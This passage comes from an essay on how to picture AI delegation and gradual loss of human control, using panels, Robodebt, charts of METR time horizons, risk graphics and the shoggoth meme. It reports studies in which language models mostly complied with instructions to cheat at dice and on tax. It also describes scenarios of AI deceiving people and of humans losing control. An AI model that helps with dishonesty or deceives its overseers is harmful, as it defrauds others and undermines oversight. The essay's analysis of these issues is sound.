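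The human on the loop has a different problem, boredom. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels of automation on a control task, and reported that researchers had begun to discuss such levels as a way to keep operators involved so that they would understand what the system was doing. A drawing of a supervisor who has watched a screen for six hours without touching anything would show the boredom better than a circle of arrows.

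### One desk in four panels

An illustrator can use numbers to show what the loop diagram leaves out. For example, four drawings could show an official at the same desk, deciding applications for a benefit. She works 480 minutes a day in each drawing, and only the number of applications changes.

| Panel | Applications that day | Applications she handles | Her time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 12 minutes |
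| 2 | 400 | 400 | 72 seconds |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7.2 seconds |
| 4 | 4,000 | 40 | 12 minutes |

In the first panel she has time to read a file and perhaps telephone the applicant. In the second she has time to read a summary. In the third she approves every application herself, so there is technically a human in the loop, but 7.2 seconds is barely long enough to find the applicant's name. In the fourth, software settles 3,960 applications and sends her the other 40. Her desk looks exactly as it did in the first panel, and she again has 12 minutes for each application she sees.

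A careful official decides only one in a hundred of these cases, but anyone who saw only the fourth panel would conclude that she decides them all. So a person in the picture does not prove that a person is in control, even if she is a real employee doing her job well.

The fourth panel complicates the advice to show people making and using AI, because it follows that advice fully and still misleads. Dihal and Duarte include the advice among their criteria, and Smith and O'Reilly's *Visualising the digital transformation of work* also asks for pictures of the many ways different communities use these tools.

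The illustrator can solve this by keeping the official and adding the other 3,960 files. If each file were a centimetre thick, her pile would be 40 centimetres high and the software's would be nearly 40 metres, about as tall as a thirteen-storey building. The picture could show her at a ground-floor window, with the software's pile rising past the roof.

The picture should also show how the software selects her 40 cases. If it sends her only the ones that don't fit its rules, she will never see the cases that fit the rules but are decided wrongly. If the software makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the cases it settles, that would affect about 40 people a day, as many as she sees, and none of their cases would reach her. Checking a tenth of one day's software decisions at her normal pace would take her nearly ten working days. A random sample would at least give her some chance of noticing a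 pattern in the mistakes.

The office may still have been right to use the software. It would need a hundred officials to give all 4,000 applicants 12 minutes each, and applicants might prefer an immediate answer to a long wait. Simple cases may also need less than 12 minutes. A fair illustration would add a fifth panel with a hundred desks, so that viewers could compare the software with its actual alternative rather than with the quiet office in the first panel.

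### Published illustrations

Illustrators have tried to show delegation in a single image. Vasya Kolotusha's 2026 drawing for Harvard Business Review shows a robotic hand casting a ballot already marked as approved. H+ Creative's promotional post, *Harvard Business Review X Vasya Kolotusha*, calls the picture "glowing, almost ceremonial".

The ballot is a good choice in one respect, because unlike a glowing brain, it shows the authority to decide. Viewers can grasp the idea at a glance, and the mark on the paper suggests that the discussion is over.

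But a vote is a poor match for most delegated decisions. A voter casts only one of many votes, whereas a lending system decides each application alone. A reader might also think the picture illustrates an article about AI in elections. And since only a person with rights can vote, the robot hand implies that the machine has rights, which no lending software has.

The picture also leaves out most of the people in the story. Judging by the industries H+ Creative lists, it seems to illustrate Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which includes a study of a large German bank between 2019 and 2025. Software fully automated loan approval there. Loan officers could not override it, but they still had to explain its decisions to customers, using a few bullet points from the software that did not always make sense to them. For example,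 it might report an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

The officers did not want to admit they were confused. Some gave customers reasons such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when these were not the basis for the software's decision. Customers noticed that the explanations didn't fit their finances, and some left for another bank.

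H+ Creative interprets the picture as including the humans who are "still scrambling to explain" the decision, but nothing in its description of the drawing shows them. A two-panel strip could show them using only what the researchers observed. In one panel, the officer reads "unstable financial situation" on her screen and frowns. In the other, she smiles at the customer and blames inflation. A photograph of the same meeting would show an expert explaining her decision, which is the impression she was trying to give.

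Drawing the machine with a hand or a seat at the table may change who readers hold responsible for its decisions. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18 per cent fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee. The responsibility they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, while the share they assigned to the AI rose by 8. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that software cannot be accountable because "it can't be hired or fired". The study was about how companies describe AI to their managers, so it doesn't prove that a drawing of a robot colleague affects readers in the same way. It is still a reason to draw the software as a form, a list or a stamp when the story is about who should answer for a mistake.

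Other illustrators have avoided robots. The 2025 competition that Smith and O'Reilly describe, held with Better Images of AI, asked artists to picture how digital technology is changing work. It drew over 70 entries and awarded ten prizes. The overall winner, by Yutong Liu, shows people gathered around signal towers, working on their devices under a sun that never sets. The image conveys that workers are connected across time and place and hints at the strain this causes, but it doesn't show a decision passing from a person to a machine.

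IceMing's entry, a joint winner, comes closer. It shows a group of parrots, a reference to "stochastic parrots", the phrase critics use for language models they believe repeat patterns without understanding. Some parrots are tethered, which the organisers take to mean that the people writing the prompts control them, and others have more freedom. Unlike Kolotusha's picture, it shows degrees of control, and viewers can see that somebody could pull a tethered parrot back. It doesn't show what the parrots are deciding or for whom. It also suggests that the parrots' freedom is their own, when in practice a manager decides how much a system may do without approval.

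The other prizewinning pictures that Smith and O'Reilly discuss show how technology affects workers. Janet Turra pictured the rising level of skill that beginners may need, Julieta Longo showed the burdens on carers and platform workers, and Nadia Nadesan showed people held back by outdated devices. These pictures include the people affected by the technology, whom most pictures of AI leave out. They don't show the proposer or the approver of a decision, because delegation was not their theme.

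### Robodebt

A single real scandal can supply all the parts of the drawing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded repayments from people who had received social benefits. Its software was simple, and a picture can show its central mistake using only arithmetic.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The software compared the two. If they did not match and the person did not supply other records, the software spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

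An illustrator could use the example of a woman who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Averaging her income over the year makes her seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. The illustration could show two rows of 26 boxes, one with her real earnings and one with the averages, so that readers could find the mistake themselves.

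The software worked out who seemed to owe money and how much, while officials and ministers decided nearly everything else. They chose to rely on averages, dropped most of the checks that staff used to make, and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with years-old payslips. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the law, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the next year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

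The nickname Robodebt makes people think of a robot and suggests that the software was to blame. News photographs often showed the sign outside an office of Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, or people queuing there. These pictures identify the institution and sometimes the people affected, but they could accompany any story about welfare. Once the Royal Commission began its public hearings, editors could also show ministers and senior officials answering questions. Those pictures put responsibility back on people but didn't show the calculation.

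A drawn sequence could connect them in four panels. It might show the lawyers' warning, the meeting where officials go ahead anyway, the two rows of boxes, and a woman at her kitchen table looking for old payslips. The software would appear in only one panel, which seems about right for its part in the events. The sequence should not suggest loss of control, because ministers let the scheme run for years when they could have stopped it at any time.

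### Rolling dice through a machine

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested this with dice. The study consisted of 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

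Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could make more money by lying. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

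- With rules, they wrote down which number the machine should report for each face of the die.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent with rules, 50 per cent with training data and 15 per cent with the dial. Results were similar in an experiment with 597 people who had to use the method they were assigned and in another with 801 people, where those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

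The researchers attribute this to people wanting the money without having to think of themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine instead of spelling out the lie with a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Similarly, in a lending experiment described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people playing loan officers were happy to use an AI system's predictions but avoided its explanations when money and fairness conflicted.

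Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual result. But random turning can't fully explain that result, because between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the most dishonest setting. The main findings also held when dishonesty was measured by the size of the reported numbers instead of by sorting people into honest and dishonest.

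The experiment is easy to draw because viewers don't need to know anything about AI to see that something is wrong when the die shows a 1 and the report reads 6. An illustrator could repeat the same row of dice in four pictures and change only what the person does underneath. In the first picture she writes a number, in the second she writes a rule, in the third she picks a sheet of examples, and in the fourth she turns a dial. The lie becomes less visible from one picture to the next, while the payment stays the same. The researchers used looping animations to explain the methods to participants.

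It also corrects a common fault in pictures of delegation, most of which show the machine taking something away from a passive human. Here the human gets what she wants from the machine without having to ask for it plainly.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. In the dice task, they asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked a person. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human helpers 42 per cent, even though the humans would have earned a bonus for obeying. Three other models also mostly complied. The most effective remedy was to explicitly forbid false reports at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates should not be used to illustrate what AI does today.

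Cheating in the dice task costs only the research budget money, so there is no victim a viewer would care about. Köbis and colleagues also ran a version in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. Human helpers complied with 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 per cent. An illustrator who wants to show who loses money could use this version and draw a collection tin next to the dial, with the tin emptying as the dial turns.

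## Diagrams and charts of a gradual loss of control

A row of drawings can show one decision passing from an official to a machine. A gradual loss of control would consist of thousands of such handovers in different organisations, each making the next more likely, and these are too many to draw. Diagrams and charts omit the individual handovers and show connections or quantities instead, so a lot depends on which ones the designer picks.

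### Bengio's argument in symbols

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI, presented his fears about AI to a general audience at the TED conference in April 2025. The studio Odyssey Works asked the designer Stefanie Posavec for "artistic, emotionally resonant diagrams" to accompany him, as she describes in *AI Diagrams*. The diagrams had to work on a large screen in the hall and later on YouTube. She had to show how the capability and agency of humans and AI are intertwined. Capability here means the power to do what one wants, and agency means choosing and acting on one's own goals.

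She began by using wireframes, or rough sketches of the layout, to work out what the audience needed to know and in what order. Once the story was roughly in place, she and the studio developed the symbols over many rounds.

The story starts with babies, who learn words and then language. Language leads to intelligence, intelligence to capability, and capability to agency and joy. AI models come next. They are also trained on language and have their own capabilities, but people are still more intelligent. Then people outsource more and more of what they do, and human capability shrinks while AI's grows. An AI with human-level intelligence might later develop agency, decide that people are in its way and deceive them. The story ends hopefully, with people and AI coexisting because people set up guardrails in time.

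In the talk recorded in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) introduced the symbols one at a time. He told a story about his small son discovering that letter blocks could spell his name, and showed the audience a symbol for human capability, with a thread leading from it to agency and joy. He introduced the symbol for AI capability only after describing early systems that could barely read handwriting, so the audience knew what they might lose before they saw the threat to it. Other designers could use this order even if they share none of Bengio's views.

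The diagrams also distinguish capability from agency, while pictures of robots and brains don't make this distinction clear. A system can be very capable without pursuing goals of its own, and Bengio told the audience that growing agency worried him most.

The outsourcing picture is more questionable because it implies that people lose skills when they hand work over, and that AI gains skills as people lose them. There is some evidence for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the drop. But the doctors' loss of skill does not make the AI better, because developers improve a model by training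 it.

The seesaw also fits poorly with the definition of capability as the power to do what one wants. By that definition, a satnav makes a driver more capable as long as it works. A more careful diagram would use separate symbols for what she can do with the machine and what she can do without it. The first could grow while the second shrank, and the gap between them would represent her dependence.

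The story also makes two smaller assumptions that are easy to miss. It shows AI going through the same stages as a child, which may lead viewers to expect that it will end up with childlike, or at least humanlike, wishes. It also uses a single symbol for human capability, as if everyone gained or lost together. Posavec hedges in her text with phrases such as "could develop", but a shrinking shape looks just as certain with those hedges as without them. She believes that diagrams reach a general audience better than dense academic papers do, which seems likely, though she describes no test on viewers.

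### Loops and timelines

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a second argument to draw. It starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, spend, pay taxes and staff the police. If AI could do these things, much of that need would go. Several feedback loops would then push in the same direction:

1. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete companies that insist on close human oversight, so more companies let AI decide.
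2. Employers and workers expect AI to take over certain jobs and invest less in learning them, which makes the takeover more likely.
3. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who avoid them miss out, so more people join in.
4. Governments raise more of their taxes from AI profits and less from wages. They have less reason to listen to citizens, who find it harder to resist the other changes.
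5. Companies that profit from AI spend money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them automate more and earn more.

A designer could draw a gradual loss of control as a timeline or as a single chain of boxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contains a flowchart that uses a chain: better AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and finally they cannot afford basic necessities. A reader can follow it in seconds, but may conclude that each step happens only once and that the process then stops.

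A loop diagram shows how the result of one round starts the next, and it can also show why a sensible remedy might backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can afford food again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a shifted burden. The diagram would show it as a thick arrow of money from the state to citizens and a very thin arrow of influence back.

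The paper's diagram connects the economy, culture and states with arrows in both directions. The arrows are neutral, since voters can restrain an industry through the same connection that the industry can use to restrain them. A version for the public should label every arrow with an example, such as advertising, lobbying or school curricula, because without labels the diagram could illustrate almost any theory of society.

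However, a loop diagram doesn't show whether the process takes three years or a century. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, notes that "gradual" is relative to sudden takeover and may mean only a few years. A timeline at least requires the designer to choose dates.

The paper also includes a chart from a simplified economic model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Cropping the right-hand side would hide the collapse and make the outcome look good. The line shows the model's output, not measured wages, so it would be more honest to draw it dashed than solid.

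Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios use feedback only to make things worse. He thinks they leave out conflict, organised resistance and people's ability to reflect on what is happening to them, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. *Gradual Disempowerment* does address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. It argues that pressure on one system spreads to the others, for example when companies lobby against laws meant to restrain them. This gives reason to expect that resistance would be difficult, but it hardly justifies leaving resistance out of a diagram.

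Engineers conventionally mark a feedback loop R if it reinforces a change and B if it balances it, as a thermostat does. A fair diagram would include some B loops, such as job losses leading to strikes and strikes leading to limits on automation, with a question mark beside any whose strength is unknown. The diagram itself might contribute to a B loop. Jedlička argues that expectations about AI can change what happens, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, so a frightening forecast that many people believe may help to prevent what it predicts.

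The main objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to the paper, is that the scenario is convincing only if AI is misaligned or power ends up with a few people. When wages disappear, income still goes to whoever owns the companies and machines. The notes concede that most people might lose influence this way, but express doubt that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose it too, with truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The paper's reply would presumably be that every AI system can follow its instructions while the institutions giving those instructions drift away from what people need.

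To reflect the objection, a designer would need to split the human symbol into two parts, one for the owners and one for everyone else. The owners' part might grow while the other shrinks, which differs from a conflict between humans and machines and calls for different remedies. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish or incompetent. Drawing every handover as a red arrow would imply that all of them are harmful.

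### What the axes do

Charts add quantities, and the best-known ones in this debate come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR finds or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The table lists four estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and how high each would sit on two charts, both 10 centimetres tall.

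| Model | Time horizon (METR's range), minutes | Height, linear axis from 0 to 320 minutes | Height, logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 0.1 cm | 1.8 cm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (32 to 106) | 1.9 cm | 5.9 cm |
| GPT-5 | 214 (117 to 480) | 6.7 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 10 cm | 8.4 cm |

On a linear axis, equal heights stand for equal numbers of minutes, so GPT-4 lies a millimetre above the bottom and the later models rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal heights stand for equal multiplication, so the step from 1 to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. The same models then form a slope that gets gentler at the top, although the time between them also shrinks, which a chart with a time axis would show. Someone can choose the linear chart to alarm readers or the logarithmic one to calm them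 without changing any numbers.

Neither chart fully overcomes exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to extrapolate exponential growth from numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. For example, if a time horizon of one hour doubles every four months, it grows by one hour in the first four months. Someone who expects it to keep growing by an hour every four months will predict seven hours after two years, but doubling gives 64.

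A logarithmic axis turns steady doubling into a straight line, which is easy to extend but easy to misread. Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a graph of Covid-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84 per cent answered correctly with a linear axis and 41 per cent with a logarithmic one. A newspaper would probably do best to use the linear chart with a plain sentence underneath about doubling, and keep the logarithmic version for readers who want to check whether the pace has changed.

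The forecast also depends on the year from which the trend is measured. In METR's January figures, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by one year gives about 19 hours at the slower pace and 93 hours at the faster one. The older estimate of seven months, which Bengio used on stage in April 2025, was correct then, but a slide that repeats it today is out of date.

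The measurement is also less reliable for more recent values. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". That value would be 30 centimetres high on the linear chart in the table, three times the height of the page's frame, and 9.9 centimetres high on the logarithmic one. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that there are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the true value could often be half or double the estimate. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so a designer shouldn't mix corrected and uncorrected values on one line. METR's *Task-Completion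 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a release late or skip it, so the last point on the line may not be the newest model.

The choice of axis also changes how large the uncertainty looks. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 would run from 5.3 to 22.8 centimetres on the linear chart, far off the top, but would be a bar only about 2 centimetres long on the logarithmic chart. Leaving out the error bars makes both charts look more exact than they are.

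A caption or summary can misdescribe a careful chart. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* presents METR's data on a public chart and clearly states the 50 per cent success rate, but the summary on the same page describes work that AI can complete "reliably", which is the wrong word for a system that fails half the time.

A chart of time horizons shows what models can do on test tasks. Even a perfect one would not measure loss of control, because it would not show what people let models do or whether people could stop them. A bank might use a model with a 16-hour horizon and approve every step, whereas the far simpler software in the loan case effectively made the decision. Growing ability makes some kinds of loss of control possible, and a chart can show that growth, provided its title is about ability.

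### A measure closer to delegation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The 26 per cent refers to work under human supervision. This figure is closer to a measure of delegation than a test score is, because it describes who leads the work.

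The figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A company might want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether either motive affected the estimate. The caption should include this information, since people copy charts without the surrounding article. It could read: "Share of its own AI research that Anthropic estimates Claude leads under human supervision. Company estimate, using ratings by its own models."

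With only the February and August figures, two bars are better than a line. A line would suggest a steady climb between them and tempt readers to extend it, although a share cannot go above 100 per cent. The empty part of each bar needs a label, because readers will otherwise assume that people do the remaining 74 per cent without AI. The chart can't show what "leads" means or how closely the human supervisors check the work.

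### Chances that experts disagree about

Loss of control may never happen, so some charts have to show a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One question asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent and the average was 19 per cent, because some people gave much higher figures. The survey is three years old, so a graphic should print its date in large type.

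An icon array is a grid of small symbols, some of them filled in. Doctors use it to show, for instance, that 10 patients in 100 will have a side effect. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) found that such arrays helped people understand medical risks, including people who were good with numbers. The format of the numbers beside the icons also matters. According to research reviewed in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

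The medical array works because its icons stand for 100 real patients. There is only one future, so in an array of AI risk, ten filled icons in 100 must stand for ten imaginary worlds. If the icons look like people, readers may think that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. A single array of the median also hides the researchers' disagreement, the survey's most striking result. The icons could instead represent the researchers. Between 38 and 51 in 100 of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This version shows real people disagreeing, but its caption must explain that 51 filled icons don't mean a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe.

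A range shows disagreement more directly. One dot per researcher along a line from 0 to 100 would show where most answers lie and how far the rest spread. A bar from the lowest answer to the highest would be nearly useless, because it would probably cover the whole scale. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and that vague words about uncertainty lowered it more. This may reassure editors who fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty.

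Verbal scales look friendlier but are probably the most misleading option. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, uses "very unlikely" for anything from 0 to 10 per cent. The researchers' median falls in that range, but most people would also use the phrase for minor mishaps such as losing their luggage. Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that readers of IPCC sentences took such phrases to mean chances closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, and that printing the number beside the phrase helped. For AI catastrophe, the dots with a short sentence seem the best choice, and the verbal scale alone seems the worst.

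### Stripes and clocks

In 2018 Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, published the warming stripes, a chart that shows gradual change without words. It is a row of coloured bands, one for each year's average temperature, with cool years in blue and warm years in red. Anyone can see that the right side differs from the left, even though no single stripe marks the point where the climate changed.

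That makes the stripes a good model for delegation, which also lacks a decisive moment. A benefits office could colour one stripe per year by the share of applications that software decided without a person. The difficulty is that Hawkins had well over a century of temperatures, while Anthropic's estimate covers months. The stripes also have no scale, so viewers cannot tell whether the change is one degree or ten, and much of their persuasive effect comes from the colours. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which red increased the risk people perceived. If the benefits office used shades of one neutral colour and a labelled key, readers would be free to think that faster decisions are an improvement.

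The Doomsday Clock has the opposite strengths. It gives newspapers a reason to cover slow dangers every year, and because its hands can go backwards, it doesn't present disaster as inevitable. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed it in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight, a position the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose because it looked good. Experts now set the hands after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change and other dangers, including AI. The hands moved back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, and in January 2026 they were set at 85 seconds to midnight.

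The Doomsday Clock looks like a measuring instrument, but it reports a committee's judgement. Nobody can say what one second stands for, or how much of the latest move was due to AI. Midnight is also a bad fit for gradual loss of control, because the argument is that there may be no single moment when control is lost. The AI Safety Clock, which the business school IMD started in 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, has the same problem. It would be duller but more accurate to show a dial without a midnight, on which experts separately mark how much they think people could still reverse.

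### A card in place of a report

Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page Impact Assessment Card that summarises what an AI system does, its benefits and risks, who bears them, and where to complain. Twelve people in three focus groups sketched early versions. The finished card has grids that match each risk with the people it affects and a coloured bar that shows the system's legal risk level.

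The researchers then tested it online with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails for or against a system, one using a card and the other using a full report. The two documents described different systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers rated each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

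| Group | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Seventy per cent of the public preferred it, as did 58 per cent of each expert group. Some participants found it too simple for a serious decision, and one complained that a filled-in box meant little without an explanation.

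The study is good evidence that a short, well-organised page beats a long report for this kind of task. It can't separate the effect of the graphics from the effect of brevity, because nobody received a short page of plain text. It also measured how well people argued, not whether they judged the risk correctly.

Each card describes one system at one time, so it cannot show gradual change. A benefits office could publish a new card every year with two extra lines: the number of cases a person checked and the average time spent on each. Readers could lay the cards side by side and see the average time fall from 12 minutes to 72 seconds.

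## Visual metaphors for AI systems and their goals

Illustrators who want to show misalignment often borrow a creature or a story that people already know, because viewers can't see an AI system's goal or whether it differs from what the makers wanted. A chart can show the length of tasks an AI system can complete, and a card can list the people it might harm, but neither shows what the system is pursuing.

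### How a visual metaphor works

A metaphor describes one thing, which theorists call the target, in terms of another, the source. The target is usually abstract or unfamiliar, and the source is familiar. In a drawing of a computer on a leash, the target is an AI system and the source is a dog. Viewers match the system with the dog, the operator with the owner, and the operator's control with the leash.

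The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that a good analogy carries over relations rather than appearances. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, pupils should conclude that electrons circle a nucleus because it attracts them, as the sun attracts planets, and not that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner also argued that people prefer analogies whose relations are connected, especially as causes and effects. By this standard, a robot with red eyes is a poor metaphor for lending software because it supplies only an appearance, whereas the leash at least supplies a relation.

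Charles Forceville (1996), in *Pictorial Metaphor in Advertising*, asked how viewers recognise a metaphor in a picture, which has no equivalent of the words "is like". They must work out which two things it compares, which one the metaphor is about (the target), and which features carry over. In one of his examples, an advertisement shows a man in a suit with a shoe where his tie should be. The suit makes viewers think of the missing tie, and the shoe is the target because the advertiser sells shoes. The printout in the chairman's seat, suggested earlier for an old photograph of a board meeting, works the same way. Other pictures merge the two things into one object or put them side by side.

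Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that studies of metaphor in political debate use inconsistent definitions and methods. An illustrator can manage with a simple test, which is to make three lists:

- what carries over correctly from the source to the target
- what carries over falsely
- what is missing, meaning parts of the target that have no counterpart in the source

The leash metaphor correctly shows that someone can hold an AI system back. But it wrongly suggests that this person feels every pull, when an operator may not know what the system is doing. It also leaves out the company that built the system and the people the system might harm.

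The source of a metaphor may also suggest a remedy. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation, while people who read about it as a beast favoured punishment. Steen and colleagues (2014) failed to find this effect, so an illustrator shouldn't count on it. It is still worth checking whether the remedy a picture suggests would work.

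### The shoggoth and its mask

On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two monsters, which Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face Artificial Intelligence* lists as the earliest known picture of its kind. One was labelled GPT-3, the name of an OpenAI language model. The other wore a small smiley-face mask and was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", according to *Meme in AI*, a post on a mailing list about language. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

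The picture spread quickly among people who work on AI. In 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times saw a sticker of it on an AI executive's laptop, and the executive called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?*

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), an ancient race breeds them as shapeless labourers that can grow whatever limbs a job requires. The shoggoths learn to imitate their masters, develop their own wills and rebel. In the meme, the creature stands for a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, and the mask for the training that makes it a polite assistant. @TetraspaceWest told Roose that the creature represented something that thinks in a way people don't understand, and that it wasn't necessarily evil.

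The mask metaphor correctly shows that developers train a general model before they make it polite, and that this model can write in many voices besides the assistant's. The mask's small size is also partly accurate. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the first few words of an answer in the models it examined. A polite manner is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in unusual conditions.

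The mask in the shoggoth meme is a misleading symbol for RLHF, which alters the model itself rather than adding a layer that could be removed. The picture also implies that the creature is the model's true self and has hidden purposes, though researchers dispute whether a model trained only to continue text has stable purposes at all. The labels are out of date too, because developers now also train models on long tasks such as programming, which a mask represents poorly. In *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the pseudonymous essayist hedonicescalator imagines a model with many faces, including a muse, a demon and a helpful assistant. A drawing of that would at least avoid suggesting that only one face is real.

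The picture shows neither the people who trained the model nor anyone who uses it. Nobody gives the shoggoth a job, so the picture doesn't convey delegation, although Lovecraft's story is partly about masters who relied on their servants. The contrast between the mask and the creature hints at misalignment, but only to viewers who know what RLHF is. Everyone else mostly sees menace. An illustrator could show the makers by drawing workers on ladders painting the smile.

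### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

In Goethe's 1797 poem, an apprentice left alone in the house enchants a broom to fetch water for his bath. The broom fills the basin and keeps going. The apprentice has forgotten the word that stops it, so he splits it with an axe, and both halves fetch water. Finally the sorcerer comes home and ends the spell. Most people probably know the story from Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice.

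Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, applied this tale and others like it to machines in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He observed that the magic in such stories grants exactly what people ask for instead of what they mean.

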